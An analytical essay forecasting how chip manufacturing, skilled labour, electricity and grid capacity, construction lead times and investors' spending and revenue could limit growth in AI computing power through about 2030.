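Dean forecast chip output by looking at the stages of production, projecting that packaging and HBM capacity would each roughly double every year. Newer chips are harder to make, so Dean divided that growth by 1.2 and estimated that chip output would grow 1.65x a year. With chip performance improving 1.35x a year, the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

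Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close. It had 18 million H100-equivalents available, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million by then and were running about 16 million. Dean's weakest assumption was that AI would use no more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027, so wafers would not limit production until later. If Todd's estimate of half in 2026 is right, AI passed 40% sooner than Dean expected. After 2027, Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip output to about 1.25x a year. With the same rate of chip improvement, computing power would then grow 1.69x a year.

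The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. In newer work, the group projects somewhat slower growth, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI.

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI chip capacity will grow from around 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It expects growth, historically 3.4x a year and now around 2.2x, to slow to 1.25x by 2031 because of supply chain bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography.

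Europe 2031 checked its forecast against EUV capacity. It assumes that Patel's 700 machines will be in place by 2031 and calculates that they could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards. If AI got half of that capacity, the total would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the report's forecast. The 50% share is the weakest assumption, because AI companies are outbidding phone makers for chips and memory, and nothing about the machines would prevent them from taking three quarters of the capacity.

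A gigawatt of newer chips also does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones. In Dean's table, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so computing per watt improves about 1.24x a year. If that continued and gigawatts grew 1.25x a year, computing power would grow 1.55x a year, almost exactly the rate in Todd's low case. However, Europe 2031 reaches that rate in 2031, two years later than Todd's low case, which reaches it in 2029.

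The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Todd relies on Patel and the AI Futures Project, and Europe 2031 draws on both too. An error in Patel's estimate of ASML's output would carry over to the others, and ASML's newer plans suggest the estimate was somewhat low.

A single developer's chip supply could keep growing quickly for longer than the world's total supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects chip production to matter but considers it unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. One reason it gives is that a leading company can still buy a larger share of the world's chips.

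### Skilled labour

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled workers to build and run chip factories makes it unlikely that new manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative AI compute above 10^36 FLOP by 2034. They still consider a large expansion plausible.

This ceiling is very loose if it covers all the operations that AI chips could perform up to that date. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10^29 in a year. If the stock tripled every year until the end of 2034, the total would be roughly 10^34, a hundredth of the ceiling. The ceiling therefore rules out only the most extreme growth and is compatible with every other forecast here. It also depends on how much factory work still needs people in 2034, which is hard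 to judge if AI improves a lot before then.

A shortage of labour could limit production sooner at particular firms. Patel thinks that Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, probably has fewer than a thousand people making them. Each machine uses about 18 mirrors, and a tiny flaw in the coating or the curve ruins a mirror. At 60 machines a year, Zeiss makes about a thousand mirrors, which is too few for mass production but too many for a small workshop. New staff need long training before they can help.

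Countries that want their own chip factories also face a shortage of trained workers. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) found that American companies had half of the world's chip sales but the United States had only 12% of manufacturing capacity. American university courses gave students little or no contact with modern chip production. TSMC would therefore have to train much of the workforce for a new American factory, which slows any attempt to move production out of Taiwan.

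### What money can speed up

These limits might ease if AI earned enough revenue. Todd notes that TSMC spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years, and that this could increase dramatically with trillions of dollars in AI revenue. AI data centres cost about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the same $150 billion would pay for about three gigawatts.

EUV machines cost little compared with the data centres that use their chips. Three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and can make a gigawatt of chips every year. If ASML tripled the price of its machines, AI companies would hardly be affected, because the extra cost would be less than 5% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, even if all of it were added to the price of one year's chips.

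Spending raises AI chip production fastest where manufacturing capacity already exists. AI companies can immediately outbid phone makers for it. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan that had been making older chips, which gave it clean-room space without a two-year wait. TSMC expanded advanced packaging 2.5-fold in a year when demand jumped. Designers can also run more power through each chip. Patel suggests doubling the power per square millimetre might yield 20% more output from the same wafer, though this would require more elaborate cooling.

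TSMC could also make AI chips in older factories. Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's A100, made on 7-nanometre lines, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as a much newer chip. On that measure alone, old factories could add a lot of supply. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much wider, because large models run on many chips at once and lose speed whenever data passes between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran two large Chinese models about 20 times faster than the previous generation did. But both generations were made with the same manufacturing process, so most of the gain came from better design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to chips made in older factories. Dylan Patel thinks companies may resort to this if they become desperate enough for computing power.

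New factories take longer to build, whatever the budget. The boldest attempt so far is Elon Musk's Terafab project, which Intel has joined (Zafar, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is ‘Quite Behind’ in AI Race*). Musk wants it to make a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Patel thinks Musk could put up the clean room in a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process to match TSMC's. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer and Patel's figure for each machine's speed, a million wafers a month would also take about 400 EUV machines, more than the world has.

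ASML's record since March suggests that strong demand can speed up even the slowest stage. The company is shipping over 45% more standard EUV machines in 2026 than in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its second-quarter call. ASML can also afford to expand. Its quarterly profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

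Patel attributes the earlier caution to the many booms and busts chip companies have lived through. Each supplier plans for a little less than its customers ask for, and the gap widens at every step down the supply chain. If so, part of the limit comes from what suppliers believe about future demand, and firm orders for 2029 and 2030 could ease it. Those orders would have to come early, because ASML has to take its machines apart to ship them, then spends many months reassembling and testing them at the customer's factory.

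New suppliers of EUV machines will probably arrive too late to matter this decade. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them, since ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. Patel is more optimistic about China's chances over a longer period. If AGI takes until 2035 or later, chip supply may depend less on ASML.

A conflict over Taiwan would suddenly cut the supply of AI chips. Patel thinks the world could make hundreds of gigawatts of them a year by 2030, but estimates that without TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20. Flying out TSMC's engineers would preserve their knowledge, but the factories would still be lost, and replacing them would require lithography machines, which contain chips from Taiwan. According to Todd, the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2025 put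 the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. Todd thinks an all-out effort to build factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years, whereas Patel expects replacing TSMC's capacity to take a long time. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI progress would not stop, but developers would have to rely on a stock of chips that had almost stopped growing.

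## Electricity, construction and lead times

A chip adds to the world's computing power only once a data centre has room and electricity for it. At the end of 2025, companies were running about four fifths of the AI computing power they had bought. Some of that gap comes from ordinary delivery and installation time. But if power lines and buildings take longer to finish than chips take to make, the gap will widen, and growth in usable computing power will slow even if chip factories keep up with demand.

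### From chips to electricity

The power that a data centre draws is

number of chips × power per chip × overhead

where the overhead covers the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The largest clusters of early 2025 had around 100,000 of them and used about 150 megawatts, according to Todd's article for 80,000 Hours. That is 1,500 watts per chip, so the overhead roughly doubled the power needed.

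Newer chips draw more power each but do much more computing per watt. Over time, therefore,

growth in power = growth in computing power ÷ growth in computing per watt

If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5x a year and computing per watt improves 1.24x a year, the rate in Dean's forecast, AI's electricity demand will grow 2.5 / 1.24 = 2.02x a year. It would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 60 at the start of 2027 and nearly 500 at the start of 2030. US power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,230 gigawatts.

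This result depends heavily on efficiency. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected that installed computing power would grow 2.3x a year and AI's energy demand only 1.6x, which implies computing per watt would improve 1.44x a year. With that improvement in efficiency, AI would need about 270 gigawatts by the start of 2030.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. In November 2026 it projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025, so the projection implies growth of 16% a year.

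These totals include data centres that have little to do with AI. In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in total and that consumption at AI-focused ones would triple between 2025 and 2030. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year.

The higher November total makes little difference to this. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI* that more than three quarters of the new capacity will serve AI. If AI also accounts for three quarters of the extra consumption, it will use about 390 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Even if AI-focused data centres used only 100 TWh in 2025, their consumption would grow by 37% a year.

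The table compares the 25% rate with the power that different rates of computing growth would need.

| Growth in AI computing power per year | Growth in power if computing per watt improves 1.24x | Growth in power if it improves 1.44x | Improvement in computing per watt needed to hold power growth to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 2.5x | 2.0x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 2.1x | 2.4x |

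Computing growth of 2x to 3x a year does not fit the IEA's projection unless efficiency improves much faster than either estimate. If efficiency improves 1.24x to 1.44x a year, a 25% annual increase in power supports computing growth of 1.55x to 1.8x a year, which is close to Todd's low case for chip supply. The 25% is an average, so growth could start higher and then fall. AI-focused electricity consumption rose 50% in 2025. If it rose 50% again in both 2026 and 2027, it could grow only 10% a year from then until 2030 to stay within the projection.

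The IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, a little over 90 of it for AI. That looks too low given chip production. Dylan Patel estimates that the AI chips made in 2026 alone will draw 20 to 30 gigawatts. At that rate, new chips would use up 90 gigawatts in three to four and a half years, and sooner if production grows.

The IEA's satellite tracking also suggests faster growth. The capacity of "AI factories", large data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, or at least 2.1x a year. With computing per watt improving 1.24x a year, that would support computing growth of 2.6x a year, in line with chip sales. However, the IEA's forecasts have held up so far. Demand from all data centres grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected, while its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* put growth in total electricity demand at 3%.

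The IEA kept its projection low because of delays in supplying data centres, mostly in delivering electricity to particular places. Worldwide, 1,000 TWh would be only about 3% of demand in 2030. But data centres cluster, and in several large markets the announced projects would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak. A data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. Transformers and gas turbines are also scarce, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

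### The American grid

Goldman Sachs expects somewhat faster growth than the IEA. In an October assessment reported in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026), the bank projects that global power demand from data centres will rise 170% between 2025 and 2030, or 22% a year, with the United States accounting for more than 60% of the increase.

Developers in the United States are waiting to connect about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage to the grid, more than twice the capacity already installed, though they may never build much of it. The median project takes about five years from applying for a connection to starting commercial operation. At that pace, a plant whose developer applies at the end of 2026 would start operating around the end of 2031, near the end of the period in which Todd expects AI progress to slow.

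Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales hold steady, and at least 40% after another tenfold increase. Other estimates for 2028 run from 3.5% to 8.4%. The highest comes from the research organisation RAND, which expects AI to need 117 gigawatts.

The 4% may understate the burden on the grid, because Todd's supporting note compares AI's needs with generating capacity. American power plants produce on average less than half of what they could at full output, while AI chips run most of the time, so AI's share of the electricity generated would be larger.

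The 40% figure is probably too high if the tenfold increase is in computing rather than electricity. At Dean's rate, computing per watt would improve about 1.5-fold over two years, so ten times the computing would need about 6.5 times the power, or 26% of capacity. That would still require roughly 300 more gigawatts in two years, while the whole country is due to add only about 160 gigawatts for all purposes between 2024 and 2028.

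### Paying more, generating on site or building abroad

Todd argues that companies facing a power shortage could pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is only a small fraction of the cost of running AI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, or $10 billion a year if its owner spreads the cost over five years. Running it at full power for a year takes 8.76 TWh, which costs about $530 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Tripling that price would add just over $1 billion a year and raise the total cost by 10%.

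A company willing to pay triple can outbid other customers for existing power, or pay for generators that would otherwise be too expensive. Many American developers plan to burn natural gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But a data centre needs power even when a turbine is out of service, and its demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must therefore install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

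AI companies can afford the extra generating capacity, but turbines are in short supply, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster than a grid connection. It expects on-site gas plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, at most about 30% of the new capacity it forecasts for AI.

A data centre may also be able to connect to the grid before every upgrade is complete if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is under strain. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which would make such agreements easier.

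Companies can also build in other countries, though many foreign grids have the same problem. The UN Economic Commission for Europe warned in September that data centres in many regions are going up much faster than the grids needed to supply them (Global Issues, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*, 2026).

According to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), the IEA counted 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. O'Sullivan describes them as under construction. If companies finish them, they will add more than one and a half times the AI capacity that existed at the start of 2026.

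Plans to bypass the grid have made less progress. By April, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American sites with planned gas generation. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data centre development for Oracle, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests prompted an environmental review.

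Goldman counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October, and it linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Higher bids for electricity would not have solved most of these problems. Money can help reduce opposition, for example if a company pays for grid upgrades that would otherwise raise residents' bills, but getting permission still takes time.

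Goldman also estimates that developers may complete only half of planned data centre capacity in the near term. If companies planned to double AI's power supply in a year but achieved only half the planned increase, power would grow 1.5x and computing about 1.9x, instead of the planned 2.5x. The shortfall may partly reflect unrealistic plans, since first-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline.

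### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Growth in computing capacity could slow even if power, land and chips were all available at some price. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger investments have longer lead times between the decision to build capacity and its use in a finished product.

Making an AI developer's computing capacity a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what the resulting AI would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to reach customers, and then decide whether to pay for the next increase.

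Each stage takes longer than the last because a bigger project depends on slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI gives these rough figures.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
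| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by four to five years as investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year for every tenfold increase.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect on growth with OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2x a year. Without delays, the value of that capacity would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years. Suppose instead that each 2.2-fold increase is one round of investment, that the first round takes a year, and that each tenfold increase in capacity makes a round one year longer.

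| Round | Capacity at the end | Length of the round | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 1.0 years | 2.2x |
| 2 | $73 billion | 1.3 years | 1.8x |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.7 years | 1.6x |
| 4 | $351 billion | 2.0 years | 1.5x |
| 5 | $773 billion | 2.4 years | 1.4x |

The company now takes more than nine years to pass $1 trillion. This simple version roughly matches Epoch AI's result, in which a trillion-dollar cluster slips from about 2030 to about 2035. Investors are still willing to fund every round, and no resource runs out. Growth slows only because the company has to wait longer to see the results of one decision before making the next.

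The delay depends on how fast lead times rise. Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months to lead times. In that case, the same company would reach $1 trillion in under seven years, just over a year late.

The delay also depends on whether investors wait for one project to finish before starting a larger one. If companies started a larger project every year and each took three years, capacity would still grow at its old rate, three years behind orders. Lead times that keep lengthening do slow growth, but by less than in the table. At 2.2x a year, orders grow tenfold every 2.9 years. If projects ten times larger take a year longer, completed capacity grows tenfold every 3.9 years, or 1.8x a year. Growth then stays at 1.8x a year, whereas in the table it keeps falling.

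### Construction and spending since the forecast

Construction times for large data centres vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus, a data centre for more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. The developer Crusoe planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. Abilene's schedule is within Epoch AI's range for very large data centres, but Hyperion's is well above it.

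Grid delays suggest that the range is too short for many new sites. If a data centre takes two or three years to build but its power line takes twice as long, the lead time is four to six years. Epoch AI did not give grid connections a separate row, and it acknowledged that overlooked bottlenecks could make the slowdown worse. Developers shorten the wait by building the largest sites in phases, so the first buildings can run chips while work continues on the rest. They can also apply for permits before they have the money to build.

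Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about 4x a year since 2025, faster than the model's starting rate. This does not refute the model, because a developer can grow quickly for a while by renting data centres that larger companies began building years earlier. The model also implies very little slowdown in the first year or two, so 2026 is too early for a strong test.

The assumption that investors wait for results already looks doubtful. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. Meta committed to Hyperion years before it could know what the site's computing would earn, and some of ASML's customers want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Because orders like these overlap, growth is more likely to settle at 1.8x than to decline steadily as in the table, as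 long as investors keep committing money that far ahead.

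## AI spending as a share of the economy

The size of the economy limits how long investors can keep paying for larger data centres. If AI spending grows faster than GDP every year, its share of GDP keeps rising, so spending growth must slow before it crowds out everything else people want to buy. People disagree about how large the share can get. Spending by the four largest spenders had reached about 2% of US GDP in 2026, and at its recent growth rate it would pass 10% in 2029.

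### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build most of the biggest data centres. Their capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, roughly doubled from just over $200 billion in 2024 (Sharon Goldman, 2026, *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*) to $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). These plans total up to $740 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

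US GDP in 2025 was about $30.8 trillion, the sum of the four quarters in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), so the four companies' spending was 1.3% of GDP. According to the BEA, the US government's economic statistics bureau, GDP before adjusting for inflation grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because prices rose. If GDP for all of 2026 is 6% higher than in 2025, it will be about $32.6 trillion, and $740 billion will be 2.3% of it. The same $740 billion is about 0.7% of world GDP.

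These ratios include spending unrelated to AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimates that about three quarters of 2026 spending by these four companies and Oracle goes on AI infrastructure. Applying that share to the $740 billion gives $555 billion, or 1.7% of US GDP. Some of this pays for data centres outside the US. But the four-company total leaves out many buyers, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion.

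The growth rate also depends on the estimate of 2025 spending. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for the same four companies that year, which would make the growth rate almost 2.1x. Some of the growth in spending reflects higher component prices rather than more computing. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher prices for memory and other chips.

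### When spending would reach 5%, 10% and 20% of GDP

If spending grows by a factor *g* each year and GDP by 5%, then *t* years after 2026 its share of US GDP will be

2.3% × (*g* / 1.05)^*t*

The table applies this to the 2025–26 growth rate, to a doubling each year, and to a slower rate of 1.35x.

| Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Reaches 5% of US GDP | Reaches 10% | Reaches 20% |
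|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | $2.5 trillion | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 1.8x | $7.9 trillion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or 2031 |
| 2x | $11.8 trillion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

Forecasts for 2027 cover most of this range. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion, about 1.35x growth if they mean the same companies. The industry expects $1.3 trillion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' third-quarter results. Another year of 1.8x growth would bring spending to almost exactly that amount.

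At the faster rates, raising the ceiling from 10% to 20% of GDP delays the slowdown by only about 15 months. Counting only the three quarters of spending that goes on AI delays each date by about six months, and measuring against world GDP delays it by a little over two years. World GDP is arguably the better comparison, since these companies sell to customers everywhere and raise money from investors in many countries.

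All investment in the United States, including houses, roads, factories and offices, comes to roughly a fifth of GDP. AI spending at 10% of GDP would equal about half of that. Spending that much would require Americans to consume less, build fewer other things or borrow heavily from abroad, unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

Once AI spending reached a ceiling as a share of GDP, it would grow only as fast as GDP, by a few per cent a year after inflation, but computing power would keep growing faster as chips improved. If computing power per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 1.49x a year, AI companies could buy about 1.5x as much computing power each year as the year before. That is close to the 1.56x in Todd's low case for chip supply, so a limit on spending and a limit on lithography machines would slow AI by about the same amount.

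### Earlier investment booms

The investment company Vanguard compares the AI boom with four earlier US booms by how much each raised its industry's share of GDP. Railways and car manufacturing after the Second World War each gained about 1.3 percentage points, peaking around the fifth year. Telecoms gained about 1.2 points, peaking between the fifth and sixth years. AI was only between its third and fourth years but had already gained about 1.1 points, rising faster than most of the earlier booms and nearly matching their peaks.

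The chart measures the increase in investment from the start of each boom, which is smaller than the total share if an industry was already investing heavily. Economic historians give a much higher figure for the British railway boom of the 1840s. They estimate that railway building took roughly 7% of national income in 1847, shortly before much of the investment stopped. If the four companies' spending grows 1.8x a year, it would pass that share of US GDP by 2029.

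Government programmes are a poor guide to how high AI spending could go because they took a much smaller share of the economy. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. The four companies' spending passed that share before 2025.

In at least one past case, private investors put three times as large a share of an economy into a new technology as the largest AI spenders do now. There is no clear historical example of a 20% share. Past booms also show that a high share can be brief. Data centres, like the railways, have to keep earning enough to satisfy their investors.

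### Cash, borrowing and leases

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for data centres with money from their existing businesses. The usual measure of how much more they can spend this way is free cash flow, the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at three of the four.

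| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, more than enough to cover the gap, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. AI data centres caused only part of the shortfall, because Alphabet also paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up an inventory of the TPU chips that it now sells to other companies.

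Meta had positive free cash flow of about $10.6 billion a year earlier. It is in no immediate danger, since it holds over $82 billion in cash and securities. But it is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening founder Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Microsoft's surplus is partly due to late deliveries of computing capacity, which reduced its spending in the quarter from a planned $50 billion to about $45 billion.

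Companies can also lease data centres. A developer borrows to build one, and the technology company promises to pay rent for years. The company needs less cash at the start but takes on an obligation much like a debt. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together exceeded $3 trillion by late October. Leases that had not yet begun accounted for $1.3 trillion, and other orders for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's commitments exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year before.

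The total is hard to compare with yearly spending because some leases run for 30 years and some of the orders are for other things, such as content deals. Even so, the commitments make a sudden fall in construction less likely in the next year or two. They also mean that weak demand would cost the companies more, because they will owe the rent regardless.

Investors had become more nervous by then. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

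Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are profitable and can still borrow, but they have used up the easiest way to increase investment in data centres, which was to spend a larger share of their existing cash flow. Any further increase has to come from higher revenue or from outside investors, whose willingness to invest can change within a day.

### Revenue against cost

AI is already bringing in a lot of revenue. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI models, had sales of about $31 billion in the third quarter, double those of a year earlier. Over the same period, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's. Microsoft's business customers have signed contracts worth another $677 billion in future revenue.

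Part of this demand comes from AI developers that depend on investors. Anthropic's spending on computing, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, is revenue for its cloud suppliers. That revenue is as secure as any other if Anthropic's customers pay it enough to cover the bills, but if Anthropic covers them by raising money, the revenue could disappear when investors lose confidence.

Customer spending on frontier AI itself is a better test. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimates that it is currently running at about $100 billion a year. This spending tripled in 2024, grew 4.7x in 2025 and was growing at 5.5x a year in the first nine months of 2026.

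That revenue easily covers individual training runs. Todd estimates that a run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute would cost around $6 billion. The cluster would cost about $60 billion, but the run would use only part of its working life. The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips, has to earn back the rest by using the cluster to serve customers and do other research.

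By a rough calculation, frontier AI revenue covers less than half of the industry's yearly equipment cost. If owners spread the cost of each year's equipment over five years, and spending has been growing 1.8x a year, the yearly cost is about 43% of the latest year's spending, because most of the equipment is new. With AI spending of $555 billion in 2026, that is about $240 billion a year, excluding electricity, staff and any profit.

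If revenue grows 3x a year while costs grow 1.8x, revenue catches up in about 1.7 years, around the middle of 2028. If revenue growth slows to 2x, catching up takes more than eight years, and investors would probably cut spending long before then. Small changes in revenue growth therefore matter more than the size of today's gap.

The calculation somewhat understates the return on AI spending, because these companies also use their chips to improve older products. Meta, for example, earns its return mostly through better-targeted advertising, which does not count as frontier AI revenue. But the calculation also overstates the return in another way, because AI developers have to pay their researchers and other staff out of the same revenue, and only part of it reaches the owners of the data centres.

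### What $10 trillion of revenue would require

Todd extrapolates the growth in revenue to $10 trillion a year in about 2030. The table starts from $100 billion in autumn 2026.

| Growth in revenue per year | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Early 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| 3x | Late 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 5.5x | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. If revenue grew 4x in the first year, then 3x, 2x and 1.5x, it would reach $3.6 trillion in late 2030. That would be one of the fastest commercial expansions in history, but revenue would still be less than half of the $7.9 trillion that the four companies would be spending by then if their spending grew 1.8x a year.

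Ten trillion dollars is a little under 10% of world GDP. Todd puts the wages of white-collar workers at about 25% of world GDP, or $25 trillion, while the wages of all workers are around $50 trillion. If AI cost half as much as the workers it replaced, it would have to do $20 trillion worth of their work to bring in $10 trillion of revenue, which is about four fifths of all white-collar work. If it cost a fifth as much, it would have to do $50 trillion worth, roughly equal to the whole world's wage bill.

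AI can also earn revenue without replacing workers. People pay for tools that make them faster at their jobs, and companies might pay for work that is too expensive for anyone to do today, such as checking every line of old software for security flaws. But to earn $10 trillion, AI would have to do a large part of the world's office work or an enormous amount of new work. Todd therefore thinks that systems earning this much would probably be close to AGI. He also thinks they might earn several times more once companies had fully adopted them.

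Revenue can follow the trend to $10 trillion only if AI becomes able to do most remote work and businesses adopt it within a few years. Someone who doubts either will expect the trend to break, so the extrapolation is not independent evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

Many economists have doubted both. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects more than a dozen forecasts. In one of the lowest, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years. Even if all the pay for the same share of work worldwide went to AI, AI revenue would be only $2.3 trillion. Acemoglu based his estimate on studies of what AI could do around 2023, and AI's abilities and revenue have grown a great deal since. But the estimate shows how much depends on how many tasks businesses find worthwhile to automate.

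Cheaper models could also keep revenue down. Algorithmic progress keeps making existing capabilities cheaper, and rivals can release models of similar quality for anyone to run. Developers can charge a premium only for what those models cannot yet do. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, it charged less than a tenth of OpenAI's prices. Todd thinks it did this mostly by accepting a much smaller profit margin.

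A price cut reduces profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. Suppose a developer charges $3 for work that costs it $1 in computing, which leaves $2 for research and the next training run. If competition halves the price to $1.50, the developer has 50 cents left, and customers would have to use four times as much AI for it to earn the same profit.

While frontier models keep improving, developers can protect their margins by selling a better model each year. If progress stalls, cheaper models catch up and margins shrink, which leaves less money for the research that might restart progress. Cloud companies are less exposed because customers need chips to run cheaper models too, and lower prices might increase demand enough to keep those chips in use.

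### How much investment AI could justify

*Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that funding cannot keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Nesov extrapolates from the cost of the largest system available for one training run. A system of 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the one in Abilene, Texas, was due to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at that rate, about 2.35x a year, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

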